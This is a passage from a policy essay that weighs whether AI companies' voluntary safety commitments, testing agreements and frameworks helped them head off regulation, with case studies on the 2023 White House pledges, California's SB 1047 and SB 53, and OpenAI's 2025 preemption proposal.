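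Public distrust should make it harder for AI companies to forestall regulation. In Verasight's survey, far more Americans thought the companies' proposed rules were meant to benefit the companies than thought they were meant to protect the public. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey in seven countries, found that people on average preferred government to private authority over AI, although Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation.

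In experiments by Kim and colleagues, Coca-Cola's pledges made people think better of its morals and credibility, but didn't make them any more likely to adopt its position on a law. People may likewise admire an AI company for its candour without following its advice on a bill. The experiments didn't test whether a company with a better reputation has more influence when it lobbies regulators directly, which may be the more important way to forestall regulation.

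### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight promises to the White House, and nine more companies joined them later. They promised to test models for dangers such as help with biological weapons, share information about risks, protect their models' weights and report publicly on what the models could and couldn't do. The first seven promised this only for models more powerful than any then on the market.

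*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses 30 yes-or-no questions to score sixteen companies on whether public evidence up to the end of 2024 showed they had kept their promises. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero.

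A score of zero doesn't prove that a company broke its promise. Companies had to publish only what the public-reporting commitment covered, and they have good reason to keep security details private. Some signatories mostly don't build models, so the promise about model weights was barely relevant to them. A high score doesn't show that the promise changed anything either, since a company may already have been doing the same things.

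The White House commitments had no monitoring and no penalties. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han and Lenaerts, 2021) modelled companies racing to develop AI and found that voluntary pledges could produce good outcomes for society. But the pledges worked in the model because they were binding, and either other companies or an institution punished anyone who broke them.

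These promises don't seem to have forestalled regulation, though they are the closest thing in AI to the whole-industry programmes that did so in the experiment. The White House's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies to manage the risks* states that the companies intended the promises to last until regulation covered much the same issues, and that the administration would seek new laws. The administration was already developing an executive order when it announced the commitments, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023). President Biden signed the order three months later, and it required developers of the largest models to report their test results.

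Without the commitments, Biden would probably have issued much the same executive order. Congress would probably have done nothing with or without them. The legal news site Mondaq described legislators at the time as still gathering information and not close to a national law. The commitments may even have made the order easier to write, because companies that had agreed to test their models could hardly object that testing was impossible.

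In January 2025 President Trump revoked the order. As Wang and colleagues point out, nobody undid the voluntary commitments, which were supposed to last until regulation arrived and have now outlasted it. Trump ended the reporting duty because he opposed Biden's approach to AI, and he would very likely have done so even if the companies had promised nothing, so the survival of the commitments doesn't show that they took the place of a law.

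### The campaign against SB 1047

California's SB 1047 is a more likely case of voluntary disclosures forestalling regulation, because legislators had passed a strict bill before Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to guard against catastrophic harm.

The companies that opposed the California bill didn't mainly argue that they were already safe enough. In an August 2024 letter, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote that the federal government should regulate frontier AI, partly because of its importance to national security, and that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. But Congress was not about to pass a federal law, so companies that asked California to leave regulation to the federal government were in effect asking for voluntary measures for the foreseeable future.

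A voluntary federal alternative appeared the same week the legislature passed the bill. OpenAI and Anthropic announced that the US AI Safety Institute could test their models before and after release, and Sam Altman wrote that he thought it was important for this to happen at the national level. Haven (2024), in *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit*, noted that the full agreements were not public and that the announcement included no consequences for a company that ignored the results. The timing may have been a coincidence, since the institute had its own reasons for wanting access, but opponents of the bill could now say that federal testing had begun.

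Anthropic wanted something between voluntary disclosure and regulation. It wanted to limit the state's power to act before a catastrophe, and to have courts consider the quality of a company's own safety plan after one. This would have made a voluntary document part of the law while leaving its contents to the company.

Newsom would probably have vetoed the bill even if no company had published a framework or signed a testing agreement. Most of the industry opposed it, and so did prominent California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. In his veto message, he objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, whether or not people used them in risky settings, and that it might give the public a false sense of security. He also wrote that the state couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting, which suggests he didn't think voluntary measures were enough.

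Voluntary practice more likely affected the bill that followed the veto. Legislators passed SB 53, which built on the leading companies' existing frameworks, instead of trying again to impose a general duty to prevent catastrophes. Without those frameworks, a milder bill would have been harder to design, and the choice might have been between a strict law and no law. Given the veto, no law seems more likely. The frameworks therefore probably led to a weaker law than SB 1047, but a stronger one than California would otherwise have had in 2025.

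### OpenAI's offer of 2025

OpenAI proposed an explicit exchange in March 2025, when the Trump administration asked for advice on its AI Action Plan. According to Silicon UK's *OpenAI Argues Case For AI-Friendly US Rules*, companies that voluntarily worked with the AI Safety Institute would get protection from liability and an exemption from state rules on the security of frontier models. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, complained of "overly burdensome state laws" that benefited China.

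This proposal would have made the voluntary programme in the invented example a real policy. States were considering more than 781 AI bills that month, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Preemption Request Highlights State Laws' Downsides* (2025). Only some concerned frontier models, but a developer could have avoided those bills' requirements in every state by sharing its models with one federal institute.

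The government would have gained little new in return, because OpenAI had already agreed to such testing the previous August. The value of the testing was also uncertain. Leading developers had made a similar pledge to Britain's institute in 2023, and by June 2024 Anthropic and Google DeepMind had followed through, but Haven couldn't establish whether OpenAI had given the British any access before a launch. There is a fair case that one competent national tester could be better than fifty states with different rules, but the federal institute would need to be able to act on what it found, and OpenAI offered only voluntary cooperation.

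OpenAI proposed giving a federal institute access to its models for testing in exchange for an exemption from state AI laws, but the exchange never happened in that form. The Senate rejected a ban on state AI laws in July 2025, and California enacted SB 53 that September. OpenAI kept giving the institute access without the exemption, which suggests it had other reasons to allow the testing.

The federal government would probably have acted the same way without OpenAI's proposal. The administration generally favoured a hands-off approach, as Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Asks White House to Shield AI From State Rules* (2025) observed, and it had its own reasons for wanting to limit state laws. The proposal is good evidence that a developer hoped to avoid regulation by cooperating voluntarily. But the states it was meant to restrain went ahead with regulation, so it does little to show that this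 approach works.

The offer concerned private testing, in which a company would share its results with a federal institute but not with the public. If such an offer forestalled regulation, it could therefore reduce public disclosure too. The rules at risk would have included SB 53's requirement to publish a report with each new model.

### Voluntary measures as a ceiling

By 2026 the worry had shifted from what companies offered to what the federal government was willing to ask for. In May, after Trump cancelled the signing of his order on frontier models, Frazier and Rozenshtein argued that voluntary measures had become the most federal policy would attempt, when they should have been the minimum. They concluded that opponents who could not accept even such a mild order objected to the government having any settled role.

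They acknowledged that even a voluntary review has drawbacks. A developer that waits 90 days for the government ships later than one that doesn't take part, and the testing institute might not have had enough staff to keep up with new models. But they thought cancelling the order wouldn't keep the government out of AI. Officials would still get access to models through back channels, on terms set case by case, and would improvise under pressure after a serious attack.

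Events since then mostly support them. Trump signed a similar order in June that was still voluntary, and the September accord created no legal duties either. Yet ten days after the June order, the government used export controls to force Anthropic to shut down Fable 5. So the ceiling applies to standing rules that companies can read in advance, but it didn't stop officials from compelling a company to act when they were alarmed.

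It is harder to show that voluntary measures limited regulation. They would have forestalled it if the administration had been ready to impose binding rules and had dropped them because companies were cooperating. The closest it came to such a plan was Kevin Hassett's short-lived idea of approving models like drugs, and the president couldn't have required licences without a statute. Without a voluntary programme, the administration would probably have had no general policy on testing new models and would have made more of the private requests and sudden orders that Frazier and Rozenshtein feared.

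The behaviour of the order's opponents is also evidence against the idea that voluntary review forestalls regulation. Some in the industry feared that it would lead to licensing. People who dislike regulation should have welcomed voluntary review if it reliably kept binding rules away. The fear of licensing was reasonable, since California had made voluntary frameworks compulsory within two years.

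Congress could still use the voluntary order as a reason not to legislate. Members who oppose the FRONTIER Act can now point to an existing federal review process, and because the framework is secret, outsiders cannot easily show that it is inadequate. Most voters seem to want required review, but few rank AI among their most important issues, so legislators could accept the voluntary version with little political risk.
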